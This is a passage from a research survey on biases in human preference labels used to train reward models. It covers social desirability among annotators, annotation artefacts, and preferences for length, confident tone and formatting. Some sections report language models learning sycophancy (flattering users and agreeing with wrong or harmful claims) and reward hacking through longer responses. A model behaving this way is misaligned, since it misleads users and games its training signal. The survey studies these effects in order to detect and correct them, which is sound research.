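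Reported opinions also change with the setting. *Social desirability bias and mode effect*, a note from ICMA, an association of local government managers, reports a comparison by the Pew Research Center. People interviewed by phone were 18 percentage points more likely than people who answered online to say they were satisfied with their family life, and 14 points more likely to say that gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination. The discrimination question is closer to annotation because it asks for a judgement about the world, not about the respondent's own conduct. But there is no official record of opinions to check the answers against, so Pew's figures can show that the setting changes answers but not which setting gets the true ones.

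### What paid annotation adds

Most annotators fill in a web form, so they start at the candid end of this range. They also have less to hide. Eckman and colleagues observe that surveys usually ask people about themselves, while labelling tasks more often ask them to judge something else. Saying which of two programs has a bug reveals nothing embarrassing. But Eckman and colleagues add that feedback for reinforcement learning often asks for personal opinions, and some of those are revealing. An annotator who prefers the reply that confirms a prejudice, or the one with the easier explanation, tells the client something about themselves.

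Anonymity varies between projects. A client may know a crowdworker only by an account number, usually with an approval record attached. InstructGPT's contractors had a closer relationship with the researchers. When Ouyang and colleagues surveyed them, the 19 who replied generally enjoyed the work, thought the pay was fair and appreciated how much the researchers communicated with them. Such contact presumably helps labelers understand the task, but it also gives them a good relationship to protect. The survey answers may be biased for the same reason, since the contractors were telling a client how they liked working for it.

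Written guidelines probably strengthen demand effects, because they tell annotators which answer will look good. But they could weaken social desirability bias if they make a less respectable choice easier to admit, for example by asking annotators to choose the reply "you would actually use, even if the other seems more responsible".

Quality checks encourage conformity when the question has no right answer. Eckman and colleagues describe projects that hire only workers who pass a quiz, or who do well on test items with known labels mixed into the task. These checks catch careless or confused workers when the questions are factual, but on matters of taste the "known" label is somebody's opinion, and the check favours workers who share that opinion or can guess it. InstructGPT's soft cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers may have both screened out careless workers and favoured those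 who shared or guessed the researchers' opinions.

Fear of having work rejected could add to this. Many crowdworking sites let clients refuse to pay for answers that look careless, and disagreement with other workers is an easy sign to check. Suppose an annotator prefers the flattering reply but thinks there is a 70% chance that most others will pick the sober one. If pay depends on matching the majority, the annotator expects a 30% chance of being paid for choosing honestly and a 70% chance for choosing the sober reply. Other annotators can reason the same way, and the majority then forms around the reply that everyone expects everyone else to choose.

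Annotators who hide their preferences could have a large effect on a reward model. If 60% of annotators privately prefer the flattering reply but half of them choose the other one, only 30% of the recorded choices favor flattery. The flattering reply's learned reward advantage then changes from +0.41 to −0.85. Two randomly chosen annotators would agree 58% of the time instead of 52%, so the distorted data would look slightly more reliable. A developer who wants less flattery might like the result, but would be wrong to describe it as what people prefer.

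### The experiment that is missing

All of this extrapolates from surveys. No published experiment appears to have tested whether annotators judge the same pairs of model outputs differently when they are observed, or when they are told that their labels will train a chatbot. The experiments in Beck's dissertation varied the screen, the order of items and the suggested answers, but not privacy or the stated purpose.

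A direct test would not be expensive. Researchers could randomly assign annotators to a private or an identified version of the task and show them pairs in which one reply flatters the user. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop from 40% to 35% in how often annotators choose the flattering reply, they would need about 1,500 independent labels per group, and more if each annotator labeled many pairs.

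Interpreting the result would be harder, because people who know they are being watched may also read more carefully. A shift towards the sober reply could come from that or from wanting to look good. To help separate the two, researchers could add pairs with a checkable right answer. If observation improved accuracy on those, some of the shift on other pairs was probably due to extra effort. Hiding the purpose of the labels also raises a question of consent, and researchers would at least have to explain the purpose afterwards.

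### Desirable answers from models

Language models sometimes give answers that resemble those of people trying to look good, but this does not by itself show that they learned to do so from their annotators. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) asked three small open models to label tweets for six tasks, including hate speech, offensive language and attitudes to abortion, and compared the results with reference labels. The table gives the error rates under a plain prompt.

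| | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets labelled inoffensive | 72.9% | 31.2% | 26.3% |
| Inoffensive tweets labelled offensive | 3.1% | 16.5% | 18.1% |
| Hateful tweets labelled not hateful | 31.6% | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| Other tweets labelled hateful | 23.9% | 60.4% | 53.3% |
| Tweets labelled as against abortion (reference: 67.5%) | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

Kotte sorts the errors into three types. Leniency is avoiding a harsh label that the tweet deserves, overcorrection is applying the label too freely, and neutrality is playing down a strong position. Zephyr was the lenient model, Mistral and Qwen overcorrected on hate speech, and all three understated opposition to abortion. Zephyr's estimate that 43% of the tweets were hateful was exactly right, but only because its misses and false alarms cancelled out.

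The pattern depends on the task as much as on the model. Mistral and Qwen overcorrected on hate speech, but on offensive language they missed more cases than they wrongly flagged, which suggests leniency by Kotte's test. Social desirability can explain each result after the fact, since a model might avoid a harsh label to seem polite, apply it to seem protective, or choose the middle to seem fair. Because social desirability fits opposite errors equally well, neither error gives it much support.

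One of Kotte's prompts came close to testing the effect of being watched, because it told the model that it was "being evaluated for alignment with human values". The share of tweets that Mistral labelled as against abortion fell from 43.9% to 37.1%, which was further from the reference. Zephyr's share fell by about three points, but Qwen's rose by two. Other prompts did not correct the errors consistently either.

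Kotte states that the audit can't identify a cause. The models differ in their starting point, training data and later tuning, and the study has no matching version of any model without preference training. Kotte also cites work on hate speech which found that the biases of models and human annotators have different structures. The reference labels came from people too, so if those people leaned towards respectable answers, a model that copied them faithfully would appear to have no bias.

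The same difficulty affects research in which models stand in for survey respondents. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, had three models answer ten questions from an American election survey in the roles of 5,441 invented people. The models favoured socially approved answers more than the human respondents did. Asking what "this respondent" would think, a form of the indirect questioning used in human surveys, reliably reduced the skew in one model and partly reduced it in another. But the skew was measured against people's survey answers, which may already have leaned towards what is socially approved, and a fix that works on a role-playing model may have no effect on an annotator.

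Reward models bear more directly on the question because many of them learn directly from human labels. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models trained on preferences, including 16 dedicated reward models. In one test, each model scored two continuations of the same short text, one that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it. Skywork-8B, a leading reward model, looked almost perfectly even-handed overall. But it preferred the stereotype in 64% of the pairs about gender and 58% of those about occupations, and the continuation that contradicted it in 57% of the pairs about race and 60% of those about religion (shares converted from the published log odds). Among the 16 reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the reverse.

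Annotators could be causing this. Many people may feel that a racial stereotype is riskier to endorse than a joke about nurses and engineers, and their labels would then teach a reward model to avoid the first and tolerate the second. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data reduce racial and religious stereotypes but not the others, but their further results make that hard to defend. Across the models, higher scores on a standard benchmark were associated with less racial and religious stereotyping. This relationship disappeared among models built on the same base model, so much of it may come from what the base models had already learned.

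On a separate test that swapped only the pronouns in a sentence, Skywork-8B favoured male versions and two other leading models favoured female ones, although the leading models' training data partly overlapped. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that this preference is largely specific to each training run. One model also switched from opposing stereotypes overall to favouring them after they added an explicit instruction to continue the text.

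Neither study's design separates the effect of annotators' wish to look good from the effects of their sincere values, the base model's training text, or labels from other models. To attribute any of these patterns to that wish, researchers would have to collect labels for the same pairs under more and less private conditions and train the same base model on each set.

### Hiding individual answers behind chance

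Survey researchers have a way to ask embarrassing questions without learning any one person's answer. *Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) proposed that each respondent spin a pointer out of the interviewer's sight. The pointer picks one of two opposite statements, and the respondent says only whether that statement is true of them, so the interviewer never learns which statement they were responding to.

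An annotator could do the same after reading a flattering reply and a critical one. With probability 0.75 the statement is "I preferred the flattering reply", and otherwise it is the negation. If π is the true share who preferred the flattering reply, then

share answering "true" = 0.75π + 0.25(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (share answering "true" + 0.75 − 1) / (2 × 0.75 − 1)

If 40% of annotators answer "true", the estimated share who preferred the flattering reply is (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.30. We learn little about any one annotator from a single answer, because someone who says "true" has a 56% chance of having preferred flattery, compared with 30% for an annotator chosen at random.

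Randomising the answers makes the estimate less precise. With n respondents, its variance is 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.5² × n), or 0.96/n. If everyone answered a direct question truthfully, the variance would be 0.30 × 0.70 / n, or 0.21/n. The randomised version therefore needs about 4.6 times as many answers for the same precision, for example 384 instead of 84 for a standard error of five percentage points.

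That trade-off is more worthwhile the more people would lie when asked directly. If a third of those who preferred flattery would deny it, the direct question would give an average estimate of 20% however many people answered, and the randomised estimate would have the smaller average squared error with more than about 80 respondents. If only one in ten would deny it, that would take more than about 850 respondents. Both figures assume, as Warner's comparisons do, that everyone answers truthfully when using the pointer. Warner left open how far the pointer would achieve this, and a cautious person can still protect themselves by answering "false" whatever it shows.

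For training a reward model, the design is workable in principle. The developer knows how often chance flips a label, so it can replace the usual rule with

P(label favours A) = 0.25 + 0.5 × sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

and recover the right gap from enough data. Without the correction, the flipped labels would shrink the gap from −0.85 to −0.41, much as random clicks do. Randomising turns a bias of unknown size into noise of known size.

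It would also disrupt quality control. A perfectly careful annotator would match a known answer only 75% of the time, and a random clicker 50%. With 20 test items and a pass mark of 13, about 10% of careful annotators would fail and 13% of random clickers would pass. Annotators would also need to trust the randomizing device. They would probably have to toss two coins of their own and respond to the negated statement on two heads, because the developer's web page could record where an on-screen pointer landed. The method only helps with annotators who are hiding something. Annotators who sincerely overrate their own taste for criticism would report that belief truthfully, and on the many pairs where neither choice is embarrassing, the extra labels would add nothing.

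Randomisation makes more sense for a small audit than for a whole data set. A developer could ask one group a sensitive question directly and another group the same question with randomisation, then use the difference to estimate how much people conceal. Distinguishing a rate of 20% under direct questioning from 30% under randomisation would take roughly 900 people in each group.

List experiments are another way to run such an audit, with no pointer to explain. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have used a chatbot this week", and says how many are true without saying which. Another group sees the same four plus "I preferred the flattering reply". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% preferred the flattering reply. This method needs even more respondents, about 21 times as many as a truthful direct question if each harmless statement is true of half the people, independently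 of the others. It also produces no label for any individual, so a developer could use it to check a set of preference data but not train on the answers.

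## Which features of a response do annotators reward without being asked to?

Randomised questions and list experiments need new annotators, but a developer can also search existing labels for features that annotators favour more often than they should, such as length, a confident tone or agreement with the user. Researchers call such a pattern an annotation artefact if it results from how they collected the labels and a model can learn it instead of the quality they meant to measure.

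### Labelling a problem after reading half of it

The idea comes from natural language inference, a test of whether a model understands how two sentences relate. Given a premise such as "Two dogs are running through a field", the model has to decide whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). To build SNLI, a standard data set for this task, researchers showed crowdworkers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

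In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can work out how a hypothesis relates to its premise without seeing the premise, so the classifier should have done no better than always guessing the most common label. That guess is right 34% of the time, but the classifier was right 67% of the time. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of writing, the classifier was right 52% to 54% of the time, compared with 35% for guessing the most common label.

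The crowdworkers took shortcuts. To write a contradiction, they often added "nobody" or "never", or changed the dogs to cats. To write a sentence that had to be true, they replaced specific words with general ones ("animal" for "dog") or cut words from the premise. To write a neutral sentence, they tended to invent a purpose, such as catching a stick, which made neutral sentences longer. They may have learned some of this from the guidelines, because the worked example about two dogs used both the general words and the stick.

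Models that scored well on the task had learned these habits too. The best of three leading systems got 86.5% of SNLI's test items right, but only 72.7% of the items that the classifier got wrong without seeing the premise. Having a language model write the sentences doesn't remove the problem, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar giveaways in model-written data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of a contradiction in SNLI.

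The problem is how often a word and a label occur together, not that any single label is wrong. A sentence containing "nobody" may well contradict its premise. Deleting the easy items doesn't solve the problem. If a developer removes every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears mostly in the other two classes, which is a new artefact. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such patterns across the labels instead.

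### Hiding the question from a preference model

One test of preference data is to hide the prompt, or everything except one feature of the two responses, and measure how well a model still predicts the annotator's choice. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) came close to running this test on seven public data sets. It predicted choices from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and adding the prompt to the responses did not improve the predictions.

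This result is less damning than the one for SNLI. A response often reveals its prompt, for example by opening with "For a trip to Rome under $1000", and the researchers had removed questions with a checkable answer, such as maths and code. Even without seeing the question, a reader can often tell that one answer is clear and the other rambles, whereas nobody can tell from a hypothesis alone whether it follows from a premise. Success with the prompt hidden is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

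Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or less assertive. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that crowdworkers made for Anthropic. A regression on those features predicted 71.3% of the crowdworkers' choices, and a reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%. So a short list of describable qualities predicts these labels almost as well as a large reward model does. Some of those qualities, like truthfulness, are ones the developer wanted.

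### A confident tone hides factual errors

Correlations in a finished data set can't show that a feature caused the choice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the features directly. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under different instructions. In one pair of instructions, they told the models to sound either cautious and unfamiliar with the topic or authoritative and persuasive. The other pair called for either simple words, as if for a child, or long words and technical terms. Crowdworkers who couldn't see the instructions marked each response for factual errors and other faults, and the researchers checked 300 responses themselves.

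| Hidden instruction | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the assertive responses, although the researchers found twice as many there as in the cautious ones. The cautious responses may have had fewer errors because they were shorter and claimed less. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so most of them must have either not checked or checked only what sounded doubtful. Complex language didn't have the same effect. Crowdworkers marked about as many errors in complex responses as in simple ones, and the researchers found fewer.

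The doubling is uncertain because the researchers' figures rest on roughly 60 responses per condition, so 24.6% is about 14 responses, and they admit that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased. It is much clearer that crowdworkers missed most of the errors. They did so in every condition except the cautious one, and even there they marked barely more than half as many errors as the researchers did.

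A separate group of crowdworkers gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5. Those scores correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53, though good responses may sound more assertive. In an earlier experiment, a factual error lowered the overall score much less than a refusal did. Annotators who had just checked a response for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. Hosking and colleagues treat this as evidence that annotators can be primed, but it also suggests a simple remedy: have people look for mistakes before they say which response they like.

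It is still unclear whether training on such scores makes a model more assertive. The paper compares Llama 2, which Meta trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, with Cohere's Command, which Cohere tuned on preference scores without reinforcement learning. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not train the same model with and without the ratings. They call the evidence preliminary.

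### From a slight lean to a long answer

Researchers have traced the preference for longer responses from labels to reward model to policy. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined three data sets: WebGPT, in which people compared long answers to questions; Stack, which infers preferences from upvotes on technical forums; and RLCD, which gets its preferences by prompting a model to write good and bad answers. In all three, the longer response was preferred slightly more often. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found that chosen responses were a little longer on average, but that length alone couldn't distinguish them from rejected ones.

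The reward models favored length much more strongly than the annotators did. On WebGPT, their scores had a correlation of 0.72 with response length. The researchers then trained a small Llama model against each reward model, and the responses got longer. The table gives lengths in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The win rates come from language models used in place of human judges.

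| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate when the only reward was length | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To get the third row, the researchers sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it hardly rose at all, so nearly the whole gain came from moving into longer bands. (The model's new responses barely overlapped in length with its old ones there. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept them closer, the share was 15%.)

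The last row is the most awkward for RLHF, because a policy rewarded only for approaching a target length did about as well as one trained on the labels. The judges may favour length themselves, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%, while the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a model pushed to write more, but penalised for drifting into padding, learns to be more descriptive. If so, rewarding length works partly by encouraging description, which readers value.

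Past some point, making a response longer does little to improve its chance of being preferred. When researchers rescaled the reward so that the WebGPT policy averaged 128 tokens, its responses won 49% of comparisons with the 230-token ones.

The training labels can be balanced, as one would for SNLI, so that longer and shorter responses win equally often. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation with length but lowered the reward model's accuracy on held-out choices from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than chance. On RLCD, it only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62. Other changes to the training data worked better, and one halved the correlation on WebGPT without reducing accuracy.

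Newer reward models may instead be biased towards concise responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. A model built on the older DeBERTa chose correctly 84% of the time when the correct solution was wordy and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise (75% to 85%) than when it was wordy (56% to 71%). Their developers may have overcorrected for padding in training. When the researchers suppressed the bias inside the models, those four improved by 2 to 19 percentage points on wordy solutions and lost almost nothing on concise ones. The DeBERTa model fell below 50% on both, so its success with wordy solutions had come mostly from a bias towards wordiness.

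*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one feature at a time redirects optimisation pressure to other biases. Length bias has also appeared in new places. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a strong length bias in models that score individual steps of reasoning, and a new kind of padding in the reasoning itself.

### Formatting, refusals and data sets that disagree

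Movva and colleagues looked for features without choosing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each pair of responses by a few differences, and had a language model put each difference into words. With about four features per pair, they recovered two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. They also held length constant, so differences in length don't explain the effects below.

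On Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a public site where visitors vote between two models' responses, headings, lists and bold type raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which drew annotators from five countries, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. Annotators preferred direct, on-topic responses in every data set. Most other preferences were specific to particular data sets, and some reversed between them. For example, flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF.

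Annotators differed most over refusals. Refusals lost 31 points on Chatbot Arena, the largest effect there, and the effect was strongest in pairs where one model had rightly refused a toxic request and the other had complied. HH-RLHF crowdworkers tended to favor refusals, and responses that engaged with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points. Developers often pool such data sets, so a reward model may be trained on both preferences.

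Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the pairs where voters had most clearly penalized a refusal. Before the change, a reward model trained on the Chatbot Arena votes got 8.9% of the safety questions right on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, where guessing would get 25%. After they reversed 1,000 labels, a small share of the votes, the model got 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the rest of the benchmark.

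### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues looked for the origin of sycophancy in preference labels before it became a public issue in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. In their regression on HH-RLHF, whether a response agreed with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of whether annotators preferred it. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, but no feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

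They then wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and compared truthful replies with highly polished sycophantic ones. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not allowed to look anything up, and none of them was the user who had stated the misconception.

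Sycophantic feedback on users' work increased during reinforcement learning against this reward model. But choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 sampled replies made two other kinds of sycophancy less common. The language model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so some of the sycophancy came from earlier training.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) treats agreement as a fault only when the user is wrong. A language model graded 41,783 exchanges from three data sets on whether each claim by a user was valid and how far each response agreed with it, from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

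| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

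They conclude that the evidence weakens the simple story in which people teach models to flatter because people like agreement. But on HH-RLHF, the data set that both studies used, the two sets of results are closer than this conclusion suggests. Crowdworkers chose the response that agreed more with the user 59% of the time, and the regression's upper limit of 6 points, with everything else equal, corresponds to about 56%. The newer study adds that much of this agreement was with users who were right. On Chatbot Arena, the pressure to agree was strongest among users with a bad moral argument, where agreement does the most harm.

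Even a weak signal can matter after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that preferred responses in HH-RLHF were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to agree inappropriately. But in 85% of pairs the two responses didn't differ on this, so those pairs give a reward model no information about it. In the rest, crowdworkers chose the inappropriate agreement 58% of the time (8.8% of all pairs against 6.4%), which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.32. That matches the gap in the opening example about length, where the trained policy nearly always wrote the worse answer. The effect would be smaller in practice because a real reward model also scores truthfulness and much else, but how much smaller is unknown because the researchers didn't train a model on these labels.

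The grading is a weak point. The grader matched a human majority on 92% of 299 test items, but when the researchers repeated the analysis with two other models as graders, any two of the three agreed on which response was more agreeable, or that the two tied, in only 54% to 61% of response pairs. Overall gaps were positive in every data set with all three graders. Random grading mistakes would tend to shrink the gaps, so the true ones could be larger.

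It is harder to say why the data sets differ, because the people, the instructions and the responses all differ between them, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on replies to their own messages, and someone who has just defended a grudge may want support. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers played the part of a user. Community Alignment's annotators chose among four replies that one model had written to express different values.

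### When is a feature an artefact?

Some people do want longer answers, and a developer who removes every effect of length from the reward will serve them badly. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length until the responses became repetitive. Annotators in the Community Alignment dataset mostly preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Both preferences are reasonable, but a model trained on a single reward score will give everybody lists. Learning each person's taste from up to 16 of their conversations slightly improved predictions.

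A reasonable test of these preferences is whether people would keep them if they knew what they were giving up. The preference for a confident tone fails this test because the crowdworkers, whose task was to find factual errors, overlooked more of them when the response sounded sure, and no user would want that. The preference for length partly passes. Annotators are paid to compare answers to someone else's question and don't have to use either answer, so padding takes a little of their reading time and more of the eventual user's.

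Dislike of refusals on Chatbot Arena is probably a real preference, since the voters who chose the unsafe reply seem to have meant it. Reversing their labels therefore replaced their judgement with the developer's rather than correcting a measurement. In Coyne's terms, this is legitimate if annotators are meant to extend the designers' judgement, but much harder to defend if the votes are meant to show what the public wants. *Search Arena* (2025), which collected over 12,000 votes on AI search results, treats each vote as a personal preference, not a verdict on which answer was correct. Three experts agreed with the users on 68% of a sample of 100 votes, excluding ties, so the users weren't voting at random. The other 32% aren't errors, though, if a vote is only a personal preference.

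Community Alignment contains the clearest artefact in the original sense. Responses that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-wing. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. Each annotator was right to reject irrelevant material, just as SNLI's workers were right that "nobody" made a contradiction. But a reward model trained on those choices could penalise responses that stress sustainability even when a user asks about it.

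Developers can separate the cases by changing one feature of a response while keeping its content fixed, as the experiment with hidden instructions tried to do. They can also ask people in advance what they want from a model, as PRISM did. Searching existing labels can only suggest which features to test, and it will miss any feature that never varied between the responses being compared.

### Tracing a bias to particular labels

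Once a developer has decided that a feature is a bias, the next job is to find the labels responsible. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used a method that estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The developer needs a small validation set of trusted comparisons. The influence of a label d is then

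influence(d) = −g_val · H⁻¹ g_d

Here g_d is the gradient of the loss on that label, the direction of parameter change that increases the loss fastest. The vector g_val is the gradient of the loss on the validation set, and H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the trained model. A positive result means that giving the label more weight would make the model worse on the trusted comparisons. Computing H exactly is impractical for a language model, so the researchers approximated it and compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to 65,000.

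Researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response or, in a separate run, 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic one. They then ranked all the labels by influence. A reversed label ranked as more suspicious than an untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy (chance is 50%). Other statistical detectors reached about 60%. About 50 validation examples were enough for the influence ranking.

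Influence scores can rank labels well and still identify the reversed ones poorly. If the scores of reversed and untouched labels followed two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that caught 80% of the labels reversed for length would also flag about 36% of the rest, and only about one in seven flagged labels would have been reversed. Some of the others might be natural cases of the same bias, but the experiment can't show whether they are, because the researchers know only which labels they reversed.

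What the method finds depends on the validation set. For length, the researchers had used trusted comparisons in which the better response was also the shorter one. When the better response was the longer one instead, the figure fell from 80% to 20%, and the method ranked the planted labels among the most helpful in the data. A developer who drew the validation set from the same annotators would probably also import their preference for longer responses.

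## What do users' replies in conversation reveal about response quality?

Users often react to an answer in their next message without being asked to judge it, and developers who distrust their annotators' habits can turn to these replies. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and insists on a yes or no. After getting a full sentence, the user writes back, "I said YES or NO only." The reply shows what was wrong and how to fix it, which a thumbs-down does not, and it comes from someone who wanted the answer.

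Braden Hancock and colleagues pointed out in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019) that a bot's message alone gives little idea whether the user will be satisfied, while a reply such as "What are you talking about?" makes dissatisfaction obvious. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), a classifier that saw the conversation up to and including the bot's message detected satisfaction with a balanced accuracy of about 75%, which rose to about 95% when it also saw the user's next message. The gain was smaller on chats with ordinary users, who did not have to explain what was wrong with a bad reply. There the classifier's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, rose only from 65 to 71.

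### Turning a reply into a label

To label a log, a developer gives a language model the user's request, the assistant's response, the user's next message and a list of categories. The model picks a category, and the developer attaches it to the response. Liu and colleagues used six categories. Five came from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), in which Shachar Don-Yehiya, Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend extracted over 170,000 pieces of feedback from chat logs. In the hypothetical examples below, a user asked for a vegetarian dinner recipe and got one for beef lasagne.

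| Label | Next message |
|---|---|
| Praise | "Great, thank you." |
| Rephrasing | "Give me a dinner recipe without any meat." |
| Error pointed out | "That isn't vegetarian." |
| Error pointed out and corrected | "That isn't vegetarian. Use lentils instead of beef." |
| Request for clarification | "How long does it go in the oven?" |
| No feedback | "Now write an email to my landlord." |

A follow-up question about the oven could mean that the recipe left something out, or it could be the next thing a contented cook needs to know. The classifier's instructions determine how such cases are labelled, and these instructions differ a lot between projects. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat. Excluding each conversation's opening request, 36% of messages tried the same task again with some feedback and fewer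 than 2% were praise. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to classify 10,000 follow-up messages sampled from a larger release of WildChat. The model labelled 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

The share of feedback therefore halves from one project to the other, and the instructions probably account for much of the difference. When a user asked what hoods signify in a fictional world and then asked how its social classes see them, Jin and colleagues counted the second question as feedback. Peng and colleagues told their labeller to mark a follow-up question as neutral if it had no clear positive or negative cue. By contrast, the instructions in *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) require the label "dissatisfied" whenever the user might feel that way, even if nothing in the words shows it. *Reading Between the Lines*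 (2025), which studies developers' prompts, allows "cannot judge" as an answer but treats an apology in the assistant's next message as a sign that the user had complained, so a chatbot that apologises too readily would raise the number of complaints recorded.

Praise is also hard to define. *WildFeedback* (2024) includes thanking the assistant, joking with it and sharing personal details among its signs of satisfaction. Four experts labelled 50 conversations to check how well GPT-4 applied the scheme. GPT-4's satisfaction labels were 91.7% accurate, but their precision and recall were only about 73%, so it missed about a quarter of the satisfied messages, and about a quarter of the messages it labelled as satisfied were not.

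### How accurate are the labels?

Liu and colleagues labelled every user reply in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. Two of them independently labelled the same 54 or so conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.74 for praise, complaint or no feedback, and 0.60 for all six labels. So careful readers mostly agree on whether a user is complaining, but agree less on the type of complaint.

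GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did much worse. Given whole conversations, it matched the human labels 55% of the time with three categories and 49% with six, up from 30% and 22% with an earlier prompt. Precision on complaints matters most for training. Only 30% of the replies it marked as complaints were complaints according to the human labels, and it found 58% of the replies that humans had labeled as complaints.

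These figures need some caution because they are inconsistent. The reported accuracy for detecting any feedback is 42%, lower than for three categories. The two figures cannot come from the same predictions, since merging praise with complaints can correct a wrong answer but cannot introduce an error. The binary results also imply that about two thirds of the replies contained feedback, while the three-category results are possible only if about a quarter did. Newer models are probably better at labeling feedback. Peng and colleagues checked 200 of gpt-oss-120b's labels by hand and found that most of those marked positive or negative were right.

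Even a perfect classifier of users' replies would miss a good deal of dissatisfaction, because some users leave without replying. Some of the 16 people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* (2026) described repeating their input when a conversation went wrong, then restarting the conversation or trying another company's model. Correcting for missing replies is a separate problem from classifying the replies users do send.

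### What users praise and what they resist

Users' replies also depend on what they were trying to do. Liu and colleagues automatically scored the toxicity of 1,000 prompts from each log that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. In both logs, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic. Reading examples, the researchers found users praising the model for going along with requests it should have refused.

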